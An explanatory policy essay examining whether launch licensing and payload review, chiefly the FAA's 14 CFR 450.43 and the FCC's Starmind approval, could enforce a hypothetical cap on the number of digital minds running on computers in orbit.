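# Launch Licensing as a Way to Keep Computing Hardware in Orbit Under Earth's Laws

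## Why a limit on digital minds would have to reach orbit, and who can launch

A launch license is a government's permission for a company to launch a rocket. Governments that grant these licenses usually also conduct a payload review, which is a check before launch of the satellite or other cargo the rocket will carry. They created these controls for safety and national security, and because space treaties oblige them to supervise what their companies do in space. The controls might also help enforce a limit on how many minds may run as software, if societies one day set one. Computers in orbit could host minds beyond that limit, and the launch site would be the last place where an inspector could examine the hardware.

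Almost nobody has written about launch licensing and digital minds together, so the evidence is by analogy with how governments have treated communications satellites, unapproved payloads and, recently, computers in orbit. The analogy is weakest legally, since an official who can stop a satellite because it could hit something has no obvious power to stop one because of the software it will run.

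### Digital minds and the case for limiting their number

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, such as an emulated brain or an AI system with morally relevant experiences or interests. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) calls such minds "largely hypothetical" for now. According to the paper, today's AI systems could matter morally for their own sake only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in a way that is hard to see.

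People worry about the number of digital minds because software is easy to copy. A limit would count running instances, meaning the copies of a digital mind that computers are running at a given time, and would exclude copies that are only stored on a disk. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that population growth that would take humans several centuries could happen in a fraction of one human lifetime. Suppose, for illustration, that every instance copies itself once an hour and always finds a free computer. One mind would become 2<sup>24</sup>, or nearly 17 million, within a day. A real population would run out of computers first, and hardware is also the constraint that a government could hope to control.

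Growth far short of that would strain institutions designed for populations that increase slowly. Shulman and Bostrom write that if digital minds had an equal claim to a basic income, their growing numbers could soon exhaust the state's means. An equal stipend would have to fall below what a human needs to live. Wages could sink toward the cost of running a machine. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that under a rule of "one AI instance, one vote", most power would go to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest.

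From here it is a short step to a population cap, a legal limit on how many instances of digital minds may run, but the two texts that people cite for a cap stop short of proposing one. Shulman and Bostrom discuss quotas through a thought experiment in which people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. They reason that societies would then restrict reproduction, perhaps by making parents post a bond for each child's needs or by issuing permits under a quota. Restrictions acceptable for humans with such powers may be acceptable for digital minds too. This argument supports the fairness of some limit but doesn't specify a number.

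Bostrom and Shulman (2023) go further in a later list of theses, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They hold that AI reproduction "must be regulated" so that nobody creates minds whose lives would not be adequately good, and note that a firm producing digital workers may have none of a parent's sympathies. They also think that a society able to mass-produce minds loyal to any cause must either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the production. They do not favor small numbers for their own sake, since they want superintelligent digital minds to exist and thrive. They offer all of this tentatively, and say that a call for government regulation would be premature given what was known at the time. A fixed cap is the simplest version of what they describe and the easiest to reason about, but it is an extrapolation from their texts.

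A serious objection to any such limit is that it would infringe reproductive liberty if applied to humans, as Shulman and Bostrom concede. They also propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. But they argue that equal status does not require identical rules where abilities differ so much. That argument works for a rule on the rate of copying, but less well for a cap so low that it excludes minds whose upkeep someone is able and willing to pay for.

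### How a cap leaks

Bostrom and Shulman write that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including privately owned machines, because so much of moral importance could happen inside computers. This point matters more here than the quota. They imagine a digital mind that inspects a private computer with full access, reports whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memories of everything else.

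Mind-hosting compute is hardware that can run one or more digital minds. If the law caps digital minds at one million instances but uninspected hardware can run another million, the cap is in practice two million. This gap would also be worse than its size suggests, because the people with the most to hide would be the first to use it. Someone who wanted to run miserable minds, or a bloc of loyal voters, would pay extra for a computer that no inspector could visit.

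Someone who wanted to evade a cap on digital minds would look first to a country that had refused to join it, where a data center would be cheaper than in orbit and technicians could service it in person. Bostrom and Shulman observe that organizations made of closely aligned digital agents could spread over many jurisdictions and so withstand action by any single state. They prefer multilateral rules to a burdensome rule that one country adopts alone. Orbit could therefore undermine a cap only after most of the countries with large data centers had accepted it, and only then would closing that gap be worth much effort.

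Computers may be in orbit by then for reasons unrelated to evasion. *In orbit* (Lupi and de Sá e Frade, 2026), a legal survey of data centers in space, lists near-continuous solar power and freedom from the land and grid shortages that delay construction on the ground. From here on, an "orbital data center" means one or more satellites whose main purpose is computing. For the more distant future, the blog Cold Takes connects a "staggeringly large" population of digital people with expansion into space. Bostrom and Shulman expect that a society with access to resources in space could quickly grow far larger than one without it. They therefore want states to supplement the Outer Space Treaty, the 1967 agreement on which space law is based, to lower the risk of conflict over those resources and of unsafe AI development in pursuit of them. They make no proposal about rockets, licenses or payloads.

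### The path of a computer to orbit

A chokepoint is a step that every route to a goal must pass through and that few parties control. The steps between a chip factory and orbit differ considerably in how well they fit that description.

Making the processor is the first step in putting computing hardware in orbit. Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, but they make them in enormous numbers, and nearly all of the chips stay on the ground. The same model can be used in a warehouse or a satellite, so the manufacturer cannot tell from the chip where it will end up.

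A satellite builder then mounts the processors on a spacecraft with solar panels, radiators and radios. Satellite building has spread widely. The OECD's *Shifting market dynamics in the space economy* (2026) reports that 109 countries had launched at least one satellite by the end of 2025. As many had launched their first in the previous fifteen years as in the five decades before. Ready-made parts and small standardized satellites explain much of this growth.

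The owner of a large satellite may hire a whole rocket. The owner of a small one more often buys a place on a rideshare, a launch on which many customers' satellites share one rocket. The seller may be a launch broker, a firm that books room on a rocket and resells it in parts. The launch company may then know the satellites it carries mostly through paperwork prepared by others. SpaceX builds satellites and launches them on its own rockets. It also plans orbital data centers, so its judgment as a launch company would not be an independent check on them.

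Besides a launch company, a satellite operator generally needs a national authorization before launch and operation, as the OECD notes. A filing with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, does not replace it. These filings and other announced plans now cover more than two million possible satellites, though the filings can be speculative.

Launch is the easiest of these steps to monitor. To track every advanced chip, a government would have to follow millions of items through many hands, whereas the whole world attempted only 329 orbital launches in 2025, and all of them were conspicuous.

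### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

Three articles of the Outer Space Treaty assign states responsibility for satellites. Article VI makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, and requires the appropriate state to provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of those companies. Many countries license launches and review payloads because of this requirement. The treaty does not specify which state is the appropriate one when a company from one country launches from another, or list the grounds on which a state must refuse authorization.

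Article VII makes the launching state liable for damage. A launching state is any state that launches an object, procures its launch, or supplies the territory or facility for it, so one satellite can have several. Under the later Liability Convention, as Lupi and de Sá e Frade explain, liability is strict for damage on Earth, meaning the victim need not prove fault, while for damage in space the victim must prove it. These rules give governments a financial reason to care about falling debris and collisions, but not about digital minds, because launching states would owe nothing for a satellite that ran ten thousand forbidden instances without hitting anything. Lupi and de Sá e Frade point out that the drafters had physical damage in mind and that even lost data fits the rules badly.

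Under Article VIII, the launching state that registers an object, called the state of registry, keeps jurisdiction and control over it while it is in space. If there are several launching states, they must agree under the Registration Convention on which one registers the object. A computer in orbit therefore stays under some country's law, much as a ship at sea does under its flag. Lupi and de Sá e Frade treat the register as the first thing that determines which licensing, data protection and security rules apply. They warn that satellites with owners and suppliers in several countries may face competing claims of authority.

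Law therefore applies in orbit, but the treaty lets each state decide whether to use its powers for a purpose such as a population cap. If the state of registry has no cap, or has one and doesn't enforce it, another state that objects has no right under Article VIII to switch the satellite off.

### Who launches

How much one government would achieve by refusing launch licenses depends on the share of the world's launches it controls. Those shares were very unequal in 2025, although published totals differ and some of the differences matter for licensing.

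Many of the figures in circulation come from the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who keeps running totals on the *Satellite statistics* page of his website, Jonathan's Space Pages. Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country* (2026) and Aviation Week's *SpaceOps* (2026) both use his data and count 329 attempts in 2025. *Global Orbital Space Launches*, a review of the year by the consultancy BryceTech, counts 325 because it leaves out five test flights of Starship, SpaceX's new heavy rocket, that Payload includes, and it has one more Chinese launch.

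How each source counts Rocket Lab's launches makes a larger difference. The American company flew 17 of its 18 missions from Mahia in New Zealand. BryceTech counts those 17 toward the United States, where the company has its headquarters, while Payload leaves them out of the American total. Under treaty law, New Zealand is a launching state for all 17, however they are counted, because they launched from its territory.

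| Measure for 2025 | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Launches by the launch company's home country | World 325; United States 193; China 93; Russia 17; Europe 8; India 5; Japan 4; South Korea 2; Australia, Iran and Israel 1 each | BryceTech |
| Launch attempts, with Rocket Lab's New Zealand flights kept apart | World 329; United States 181; China 92; Rocket Lab from New Zealand 17; Europe 8 | Payload |
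| Launch attempts by company | SpaceX 170 (165 Falcon 9, 5 Starship); Rocket Lab 18; Arianespace 7; United Launch Alliance 6; Blue Origin 2 | Payload |
| SpaceX's share of launches | 165 of 325 (51%) | BryceTech |
| SpaceX's share of spacecraft launched | 3,854 of 4,544 (85%) | BryceTech |
| SpaceX's share of spacecraft mass launched | About 2,225 of 2,712 tonnes (82%) | BryceTech |
| Payload mass by owner's country | United States 2,921 tons; China 338; Russia 67 | Aviation Week |
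| Payload mass by owner's country | World 3,194 tonnes; United States 2,712 | Jonathan's Space Pages |

The figure 2,712 appears twice in the table by coincidence, once as BryceTech's estimate for the whole world and once as McDowell's for American owners. The two American masses in the last rows differ, although both derive from McDowell. By either figure, American owners put up at least eight times as much mass as Chinese owners did.

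The counts for 2026 are incomplete. *В августе 2026 года ракеты стартовали почти каждый день* (Dexter, 2026), a news item on the Russian site iXBT, reports 205 orbital launches worldwide by August 31, including 26 in August. An undated count on Jonathan's Space Pages lists 226 attempts, 121 of them American, and 220 that reached orbit. At August's pace, the total would reach 226 in late September. The site also lists 3,244 payloads with a mass of about 2,121 tonnes, of which American owners account for 1,811 tonnes and Chinese owners for 214.5.

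SpaceX's main rocket, the Falcon 9, had flown 126 times in 2026 by December 4 (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX launches 4 Earth-observing radar satellites, and 1 mystery spacecraft, to orbit*), so it will almost certainly end the year well short of its 165 flights in 2025. November was the first month since November 2022 without a Falcon 9 launch for Starlink, the company's own internet constellation (Wall, 2026, *A vision of the future*).

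One government licenses the company that launches more than four fifths of all mass sent to orbit. If that government enforced a population cap by refusing to license launches of mind-hosting compute, it would close the cheapest and largest route to orbit for that hardware. But China's 338 tons would still carry a great many computers, and much of the world's launch demand never reaches the open market because, the OECD notes, governments often require their own satellites to fly on their own rockets.

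By mid-2026 twelve countries had shown they could place an object in orbit. The OECD lists them in order of first success: Russia (as the Soviet Union), the United States, France, Japan, China, the United Kingdom, India, Israel, Iran, North Korea, New Zealand and South Korea. Britain reached orbit once, in 1971, from a base in Australia, and ended the program the same year. Twelve countries are few enough for a treaty negotiation, but they include Iran and North Korea, and more countries are trying to reach orbit.

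### Four questions for judging the cases

Whether launch controls could keep computers that host digital minds on the ground depends on four questions. The controls could sometimes still work despite a bad answer to one of them. For instance, if a state could reliably see and govern what a satellite computed after launch, it would matter less that reviewers had failed to recognize the computer beforehand.

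1. Does every route to orbit pass a state that would refuse? A single willing state with a rocket is enough to break the control, provided that it will carry foreign customers or wants the minds for itself. The number of countries able to launch matters less than the number that would say yes.

2. Can the reviewer recognize the hardware? A computer that sorts satellite images may be able to run a digital mind as well, and its owner can send up new software after launch. Capacity is a poor guide to a head count, too. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human ones, so the same machine might host a few fast minds or many slow ones. The public often knows very little about a payload. Of the five satellites that a Falcon 9 carried on December 4, 2026, four were for radar observation of Earth and the fifth was, in Wall's headline, a "mystery spacecraft".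 Licensing officials may well have known what it was, but a foreign government with a cap to enforce would have had to take their word.

3. Does the law allow refusal on this ground? Licensing officials can refuse only for the reasons that their statutes give them. A reviewer might identify an orbital data center correctly, believe that it would break a population cap, and still have to approve it.

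4. Does control last after launch? Approval happens once, and a satellite may work for years, during which its software, its owner and its customers can all change. Article VIII leaves the state of registry with jurisdiction for the whole of that time. Jurisdiction is a right to give orders, and somebody on the ground still has to be able to make the satellite obey.

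## The United States payload review

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses American commercial rocket launches. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) divides the agency's evaluation of an application into five parts: safety, national policy, the payload, the company's ability to pay for damage, and the environment. Only the payload review deals mainly with the satellite itself. SpaceX, the cheapest way to orbit, flies under FAA licenses, so private owners who use it will normally have to pass this review.

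Section 450.43 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 450.43) governs the payload review. The government publishes it online in the eCFR as *Payload review and determination*.

### From application to decision

The launch company usually requests the payload review as part of its license application. The FAA's *Payload Reviews* explains that a satellite's owner or operator may also request one separately and in advance, to find out before a rocket is ready whether the satellite can fly.

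However, the license requirement applies to whoever launches the rocket, not to customers who only buy room on it. Under the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on launches, operations, and reentries*, anyone launching a rocket from the United States needs a license, and so do American citizens and companies launching one abroad. An American company that puts its computers on an Indian company's rocket in India therefore avoids the FAA's payload review, though it must still follow other American rules, such as export controls.

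The applicant declares the payload's name, function, size, weight and composition, and any hosted payloads (equipment on the satellite that often belongs to someone else). The applicant also names the owner and operator and reports foreign ownership, which for a corporation means holdings of 10 percent or more, according to FAA guidance (2023). Finally, the applicant describes any dangerous materials, the planned orbit, what the owner intends to do with the satellite over its lifetime, and any encryption of its stored data and radio links.

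Officials next send the application to other agencies. The Defense Department checks for threats to national security, and the State Department checks for conflicts with foreign policy or treaties. The FAA's guidance lists ten partner agencies. Three deal with nuclear material and one, the Coast Guard, deals with flights over navigable water, but none has computing or AI as its area of responsibility. The Secretary of Transportation, acting through the FAA, makes the decision, and the partner agencies only advise.

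To approve a payload, the FAA must determine that it has every other license the law requires. The FAA must also determine that launching it would not jeopardize public health and safety, the safety of property, US national security or foreign policy interests, or the country's international obligations. According to the guidance, these criteria "are not detailed" and rest on "over-arching considerations".

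If an issue would block approval, the FAA must describe it in writing, and the applicant may answer or amend the application. If the FAA still refuses, it must give written reasons, and the applicant may seek further review. Section 50912 of Title 51 of the U.S. Code also gives a payload's owner the right to a formal hearing when the Secretary prevents a launch, and lets courts review the final decision. A refusal made for an unstated reason would be hard to defend at a hearing or in court.

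Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary may add a license term that lets officials verify on site that a launch matches the application, so the FAA does not have to rely on paperwork. This could plausibly include inspecting the satellite, which might reveal undeclared cargo. But the inspectors would compare the satellite with what the applicant had declared, and an applicant does not have to declare much about a computer.

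### What the FAA leaves to other agencies

Under paragraph (b) of the rule, the FAA does not judge the dangers of those aspects of a payload that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) or the Commerce Department regulates. It also does not judge payloads that the US government owns or operates.

The exception for the FCC and Commerce follows the way Congress divided authority over space activities. The FCC licenses a satellite's radio and applies rules on debris. Commerce licenses remote sensing, mostly observing Earth with cameras or radar. The FAA licenses launch and reentry. Its earlier rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Payloads not subject to review* (2011), exempted FCC-regulated payloads from its review entirely, and nearly every working satellite has a radio. The current rule exempts only the aspects of a payload that the FCC or Commerce regulates, so the FAA still reviews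 the rest.

The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) lists orbital computing among several activities that "fall outside of the existing legislative authorities". The FAA can consider the computer, but it is deciding whether the launch would do harm, so what the computer does over the next five years matters only as far as officials can connect it with that harm.

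The exemption for government payloads would leave a larger gap in a population cap. A federal agency could launch as many digital minds as it liked without an FAA finding. The exemption covers payloads "owned or operated" by the government, so a contractor could also run minds on a satellite that an agency owned. Other countries would probably not accept a cap on those terms, and might copy the exemption.

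Paragraph (a), however, would make it easy to add a cap to the payload review. Suppose Congress created an agency for digital minds and made it illegal to launch mind-hosting compute without a certificate from that agency. The FAA would then have to check for the certificate before approving the payload, but it would not need to amend 14 CFR 450.43 or know anything about minds. The statute separately forbids license holders to launch a payload that violates any American law on launching payloads.

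### Approval by class

Under the rule, the FAA may make findings about a whole class of payload, such as communications, remote sensing or navigation, because reviewing hundreds of near-identical satellites one by one would overwhelm the process. Each satellite in an approved class is still subject to verification before launch that it would not cause any of the listed harms. The rule does not specify how thorough this verification must be.

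This arrangement suits computers badly. Unlike communications satellites of the same design, which do roughly the same job, orbital data centers of the same design may share only their hardware, and their owners can load different software later. If the FAA made orbital data centers a class, it would review the first satellite closely and then check only whether later ones matched it. The class would at least give the enforcers of a future cap a list of satellites to examine.

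### The form for a satellite of unlicensed minds

A hypothetical company has built a satellite full of AI chips and intends to run several thousand digital minds on it without anyone's permission. It fills in the payload review form truthfully but gives only the required information.

| Item to declare | What the company writes | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Name and function | Harbor-1; data processing for commercial customers | That some of the data processing is minds |
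| Size, weight, composition, hosted payloads | 2 tonnes; 100 square meters of solar panels; processors, batteries, radiators; no hosted payloads | The model and number of the chips, unless an official asks |
| Owner and operator | The company, for both | The customers who rent the computing time |
| Foreign ownership | None of 10 percent or more | Smaller foreign holdings, and all foreign customers |
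| Hazardous, radioactive and explosive materials | Thruster propellant and batteries, with amounts | Nothing relevant |
| Orbit, and the point where the launch company's control ends | Exact figures | Nothing relevant |
| Intended operations, life span, disposal | Computing services for five years, then burn-up in the atmosphere | How many instances will run, and any software loaded later |
| Encryption | AES-256 | Everything that passes through the encrypted links |
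| Other necessary information | Blank | Whatever nobody thought to ask |

A good engineer could use the area of the solar panels to deduce more than the company wrote. Sunlight in Earth orbit delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter, so 100 square meters of panels that convert 30 percent of it would produce about 41 kilowatts. That is enough for a few dozen AI chips drawing around a kilowatt each. No communications satellite needs that many, so the reviewer could recognize a powerful computer and estimate its maximum capacity, but could not tell from the power estimate whether it would run minds or weather models.

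The encryption answer is poorly suited to enforcing a cap. The FAA's guidance treats encryption as protection against hackers who might seize a satellite, and an operator that uses AES-256, a standard cipher, need only say so. The operator doesn't have to say who else holds a key, which an inspector of digital minds would want to know.

None of the grounds for refusal clearly fits Harbor-1 today. No American law requires a license to run a digital mind, so the minds are "unlicensed" only in the imagined scenario, and the company has every permit it needs. The satellite threatens nobody's health or property on the ground. A lawyer could argue that the minds on board are part of the public whose health and safety the law protects, but it would be remarkable for a court to accept this before Congress had given digital minds any legal standing.

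International obligations would be a strong ground for rejecting a payload if the United States had joined a treaty that capped digital minds and covered hardware in orbit. Foreign policy might also be a ground if close allies had their own caps and objected to the launch. The diplomacy needed for either has not happened.

The remaining ground, national security, is the one officials can interpret most broadly. They could use it to refuse a satellite that ran thousands of agents for a hostile government, or one carrying an AI system that they thought dangerous and wanted to keep within reach. But they would be refusing a particular owner or system. A company that posed no threat would still get approval, even if it ran too many contented minds.

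The rule lets the FAA demand other information, but only what it needs to decide on the grounds already listed. Before asking how many minds Harbor-1 would run, an official would have to explain what the number had to do with safety, security, foreign policy or a treaty.

### How far national security has stretched

The FAA has refused a payload on national security grounds even though the payload itself seems to have been harmless. It belonged to Momentus, an American company that builds tugs for moving small satellites between orbits, and the FAA refused it on May 10, 2021. SpaceNews called such refusals rare. The FAA's letter cited concerns raised during consultation about the company's "current corporate structure". The Defense Department had raised the issue of foreign ownership months earlier. Momentus had already lost a place on a SpaceX rideshare that January because of the delay,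 and it lost a second in June because of the refusal.

Momentus's Russian co-founder, Mikhail Kokorich, had already resigned as chief executive in January. In March, he and a firm owned by another founder and his wife had agreed to sell their shares within three years. The FAA's letter allowed for a new application. In June, the company reached a security agreement with the government. Via Satellite (2021) described the agreement as opening a path to flight approval. Momentus had to tighten its security and appoint a director acceptable to the committee that vets foreign investment. In a later statement, issued when it completed the agreement's requirements, Momentus said it had flown four missions and deployed 17 customer payloads.

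The case shows that the review can keep finished hardware on the ground, and that one department's objection can be enough. It also suggests that if the FAA refused Harbor-1, the company would offer to fix the problems cited in the letter. A government can easily verify a change in shareholders, but once the satellite was in orbit, a promise not to run digital minds would be very hard to check.

Varda Space launched a capsule in 2023 to make drug crystals in weightlessness, without yet having a license to bring it back. The FAA denied it a reentry license while the capsule was in orbit and granted one only later, according to Space Explored's *The FAA will now require reentry licenses before launch for payloads* (2024). After this one embarrassing case, the agency quickly tightened its practice, and it now requires the reentry license before such a launch. But Varda needed a second license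 because its crystals were of no use until they landed. A data center sends its results down by radio, so its owner may never need the FAA's permission again after launch.

### A payload that Congress banned for its purpose

On October 30, 2000, Congress enacted a ban on one kind of payload, which is now section 50911 of Title 51 of the U.S. Code, *Space advertising*. The Secretary of Transportation may not license the launch of a payload containing material for "obtrusive space advertising" or waive the license requirement for one, and license holders may not launch one. A logo on the side of a rocket remains legal. The only amendment on record, from 2010, renumbered the section.

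The ban on billboards in orbit applies even if the applicant proves that the billboard is safe, secure and diplomatically harmless, because the section overrides the rest of the launch chapter and "any other provision of law". A ban on launching computing hardware that hosts minds without a certificate could copy this wording almost unchanged. It would take the decision away from officials, who now have to fit every objection under a few general grounds.

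The wording works well for advertising partly because advertisements have to be seen. The chapter defines obtrusive space advertising as advertising in space that a person on the ground can recognize without a telescope or other device, so an advertiser who lied on the application would be caught once the advertisement appeared. Digital minds can do their work unseen, so a ban based on the owner's purpose would depend on the owner's honesty. A workable version would probably have to cover hardware above some capacity and then exempt approved uses.

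The ban is also limited to launches licensed by the United States. It covers a foreign advertiser who books a Falcon 9, because section 50911 applies to the launch regardless of where the customer comes from, but it doesn't cover one who books a Chinese rocket. Even an American advertiser could use a foreign launch company without breaking the section, although other American laws might restrict this.

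Congress saw this problem and, in a note to the section, asked the President to negotiate agreements with "foreign launching nations" to prohibit obtrusive advertising in space. The note defines these nations much as the space treaties define launching states. But Congress did not require the talks or set a deadline. That may be good enough for billboards, but a cap on digital minds would need the agreements far more, because one willing launching state could undo it.

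### Faster launches and waived laws

American policy is moving toward fewer obstacles to launch, and in recent years it has favored promoting commercial launches over regulating them. The FAA has always had both jobs because the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 told the Transportation Department to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" commercial launches as well as regulate them, according to the Congressional Research Service.

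Part 450, which contains the payload review, took effect in March 2021 and replaced four older sets of rules. Companies could keep their old licenses for five years. Since March 2026 every launch license has come under Part 450, and David (2026) lists Falcon 9, Rocket Lab's Electron and United Launch Alliance's Vulcan among the rockets that moved to it. One license can now cover many flights, several versions of a rocket and more than one launch site. The FAA had issued only 14 Part 450 licenses by March 2026. Because there are so few licenses to grant or refuse, the review of individual payloads becomes a more important opportunity to refuse permission.

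President Trump's Executive Order 14192 set a general policy of deregulation in 2025. Executive Order 14335, signed on August 13 of that year, applied the idea to space and told the Transportation Secretary to "reevaluate, amend, or rescind" Part 450 where appropriate, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). Most of the resulting proposals came in the second half of 2026:

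- On July 30 the FAA proposed to remove 13 federal laws from launch licensing. The main one is the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires environmental reviews, and the others also protect the environment, natural resources or historic places.
- On October 6 the department announced five proposed rules. Those that the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions to Accelerate Commercial Space Licensing* describes concern electronic filing and safety analyses.
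- In November it proposed three more safety changes, for example on when a rocket must be able to abort its flight. It also announced a hiring drive and a "major regulatory overhaul in 2027", in the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*.
- On December 7 it was due to publish two further proposals, on ground safety and on the risk to launch company staff from debris, as reported by Novelly (2026), in *US moves to cut more rocket launch regs*.

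None of these proposals, as announced, changes the grounds for refusing a payload. The July proposal still matters for a cap because of the legal power it relies on. Adams and Reese's *All Systems Go* (2026) explains that the FAA is using a clause that lets the Secretary decide, by regulation, that a requirement of federal law is not a requirement for a launch license. The Secretary must find that the requirement is not necessary for public health and safety, the safety of property, national security or foreign policy.

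A law that capped digital minds for the minds' own sake might be none of those things. If Congress only made compliance with the cap a condition of launch licensing, a later Secretary could try to waive it, as with the environmental laws. Courts have not settled how far this waiver power goes, and it may not cover a separate ban on launching the payload. The opening words of the advertising ban avoid this problem, which is a good reason to copy them.

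The volume of launches may strain the review more than any change in the rules would. A national policy of August 2026 set a target of 1,000 launches a year by 2030 (Boucher 2026, *U.S. space transportation policy leaves Canada's export status open*). That is about five times as many as American companies launched in 2025. Novelly reports a further target of 10,000 by 2035, or 27 a day. The US may well miss both targets, since the market research firm Quilty Space expects a shortage of rockets through 2030. But an agency trying to meet these targets will want to approve payloads by class and avoid long arguments about what a computer is for. Jan Hasselman, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, objects that the government is cutting oversight of space just when it is most needed.

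### Plans for a regulator of orbital computing

The Outer Space Treaty requires the government to authorize private activities in orbit, but US policymakers have argued for a decade over who should authorize those that no agency clearly regulates. SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) describes how the Obama administration chose the Transportation Department, a bill to give the role to the Commerce Department instead almost passed in 2018, and a Biden administration plan stalled in Congress in 2023.

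Executive Order 14335 assigned Commerce the task of finding a solution. In March 2026, Commerce proposed a voluntary "Space Commerce Certification". The proposal lists orbital data centers among the activities that may need their own commitments. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that it is not a formal rulemaking and that Commerce believes its existing powers are sufficient. The FAA could accept the certificate in place of its own consultation on national security, foreign policy and treaties, but it would still check the payload for safety.

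Harbor-1 would be easier to get approved under this scheme than under the payload review. The Office of Space Commerce proposes a presumption of approval and a decision within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagree. Commerce could refuse for only four reasons. Three resemble the FAA's existing grounds, and the fourth is that the applicant is unlikely or unable to keep its commitments. An agency that objected would have to identify a "specific and compelling" risk, explain why refusal or a condition would be effective against it, and show that no less restrictive measure would be enough. Generalized concerns, such as unease about thousands of minds in orbit, could not block a certificate on their own.

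The proposal would give the government more control after launch than it has now. A certificate could carry conditions that still applied in orbit, and its holder would have to report important changes in ownership or in how the satellite operates. Commerce could revoke the certificate for violations, and other regulators could then act. If Congress ever wanted a limit on instances to apply in orbit, a certificate condition would be a natural way to impose it. Supervision would be light, however, and might consist of little more than periodic statements from the operator.

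Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on July 23, 2026, that a call for interested companies would follow within weeks. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, had been noncommittal about the plan the week before, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said that Congress still needed to find a solution. In *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, Swope (2026) warns that the certificate may add to the uncertainty it is meant to reduce. A company that wanted to hide minds could skip the certificate and its reporting duties, and take Harbor-1 through the ordinary payload review.

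## From Starcloud-1 to Starmind, how much computing can be launched and with whose permission

Harbor-1 is imaginary, but a much smaller satellite of the same kind has already flown. In November 2025, the American startup Starcloud launched the 60-kilogram Starcloud-1 on a Falcon 9 rideshare. It carried one Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies buy by the tens of thousands for data centers on the ground. The company used it to run Gemma, a small language model from Google, and to train an even smaller one on the works of Shakespeare. The flight showed that a standard AI chip can work in orbit and that a small company can get one there, though neither program is a plausible digital mind.

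A year later the FCC, which licenses satellites' radios, gave SpaceX permission for up to a million computing satellites under the name Starmind. SpaceX will still need launch licenses from the FAA, which include payload reviews. But the FCC case was the first in which American officials had to decide on large-scale orbital computing, so it is the best evidence so far of what they examine and what they leave out.

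### The application and its critics

On January 30, 2026, SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to fly up to one million data-center satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometers. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) summarizes the application and opened it to public comment. The satellites would exchange data by laser with each other and with Starlink satellites, which would relay it to the ground. SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive several rules, including the deadlines for putting satellites into service and the bond that backs them. It presented the project as a first step toward a civilization that can use all of the Sun's power.

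Most of the critics wrote to the FCC by early March. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) answers them at length. Amazon and Viasat, which compete with SpaceX in satellite communications, asked the FCC to deny the application. They predicted radio interference and crowded orbits, and Amazon added that SpaceX was unlikely ever to build the proposed system. Blue Origin, the rocket company that Amazon's founder owns, wanted the license to state that SpaceX gained no right to particular orbits. NASA asked about collisions, launch windows and stray laser light reaching its instruments. Astronomers worried about bright satellites and about heat from orbiting computers, which infrared telescopes can detect. Other commenters asked what so many satellites would leave in the atmosphere when they burned up.

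SpaceX replied that its satellites would occupy 0.005 percent of the volume between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometers. It said it would aim to make them barely visible even in the darkest skies and would start with far fewer than the maximum. It also urged the FCC to cancel Viasat's own licenses.

### What the FCC required

The approval came on November 25, 2026, in an order numbered DA 26-1273. It is 14 pages long, according to Boucher (2026), in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*. Its conditions mostly concern radio frequencies and debris:

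- The satellites may use radio only for backup and emergencies, to report their condition, let operators track them and receive commands. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* adds that SpaceX must immediately stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference. SpaceX had applied for 1,000 megahertz of downlink frequencies and received 500.
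- SpaceX may use two altitude bands below 600 kilometers under its existing debris plan. Before using four higher bands, which start at 686 kilometers or above, it must file a final plan as part of a license modification, as GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) explains.
- Dead satellites must normally reenter the atmosphere within five years. SpaceX wanted to park some of them in disposal orbits or send them around the Sun instead, and the FCC put off that decision.
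- Twice a year SpaceX must report how many satellites are in orbit, how many have reentered, and how often operators acted to avoid a close approach.
- The license lasts 15 years, starting when SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works.

The FCC also set deadlines, listed in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026). The last column of the table gives the minimum average pace SpaceX would need to meet each one.

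| Deadline | Satellites that must be operating | Satellites to add per year since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 1 | |
| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | About 133,000 |
| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |

SpaceX asked for no deadlines, but the FCC set a schedule that requires almost no deployment for seven years and then a very large amount. For comparison, the whole world launched 4,544 spacecraft in 2025, by BryceTech's count. GeekRadar notes that a launch alone does not meet a deadline, because the satellite must also reach its assigned orbit and work there.

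Regulators use such deadlines to stop companies from holding frequencies that they never use and others want. That makes sense for radio, but it would work against a population cap. A company that launched computers slowly, or stopped at 50,000 because a cap left no lawful use for more, would put its license at risk. If a cap ever covered orbit, someone would have to rewrite these terms or exempt license holders from them.

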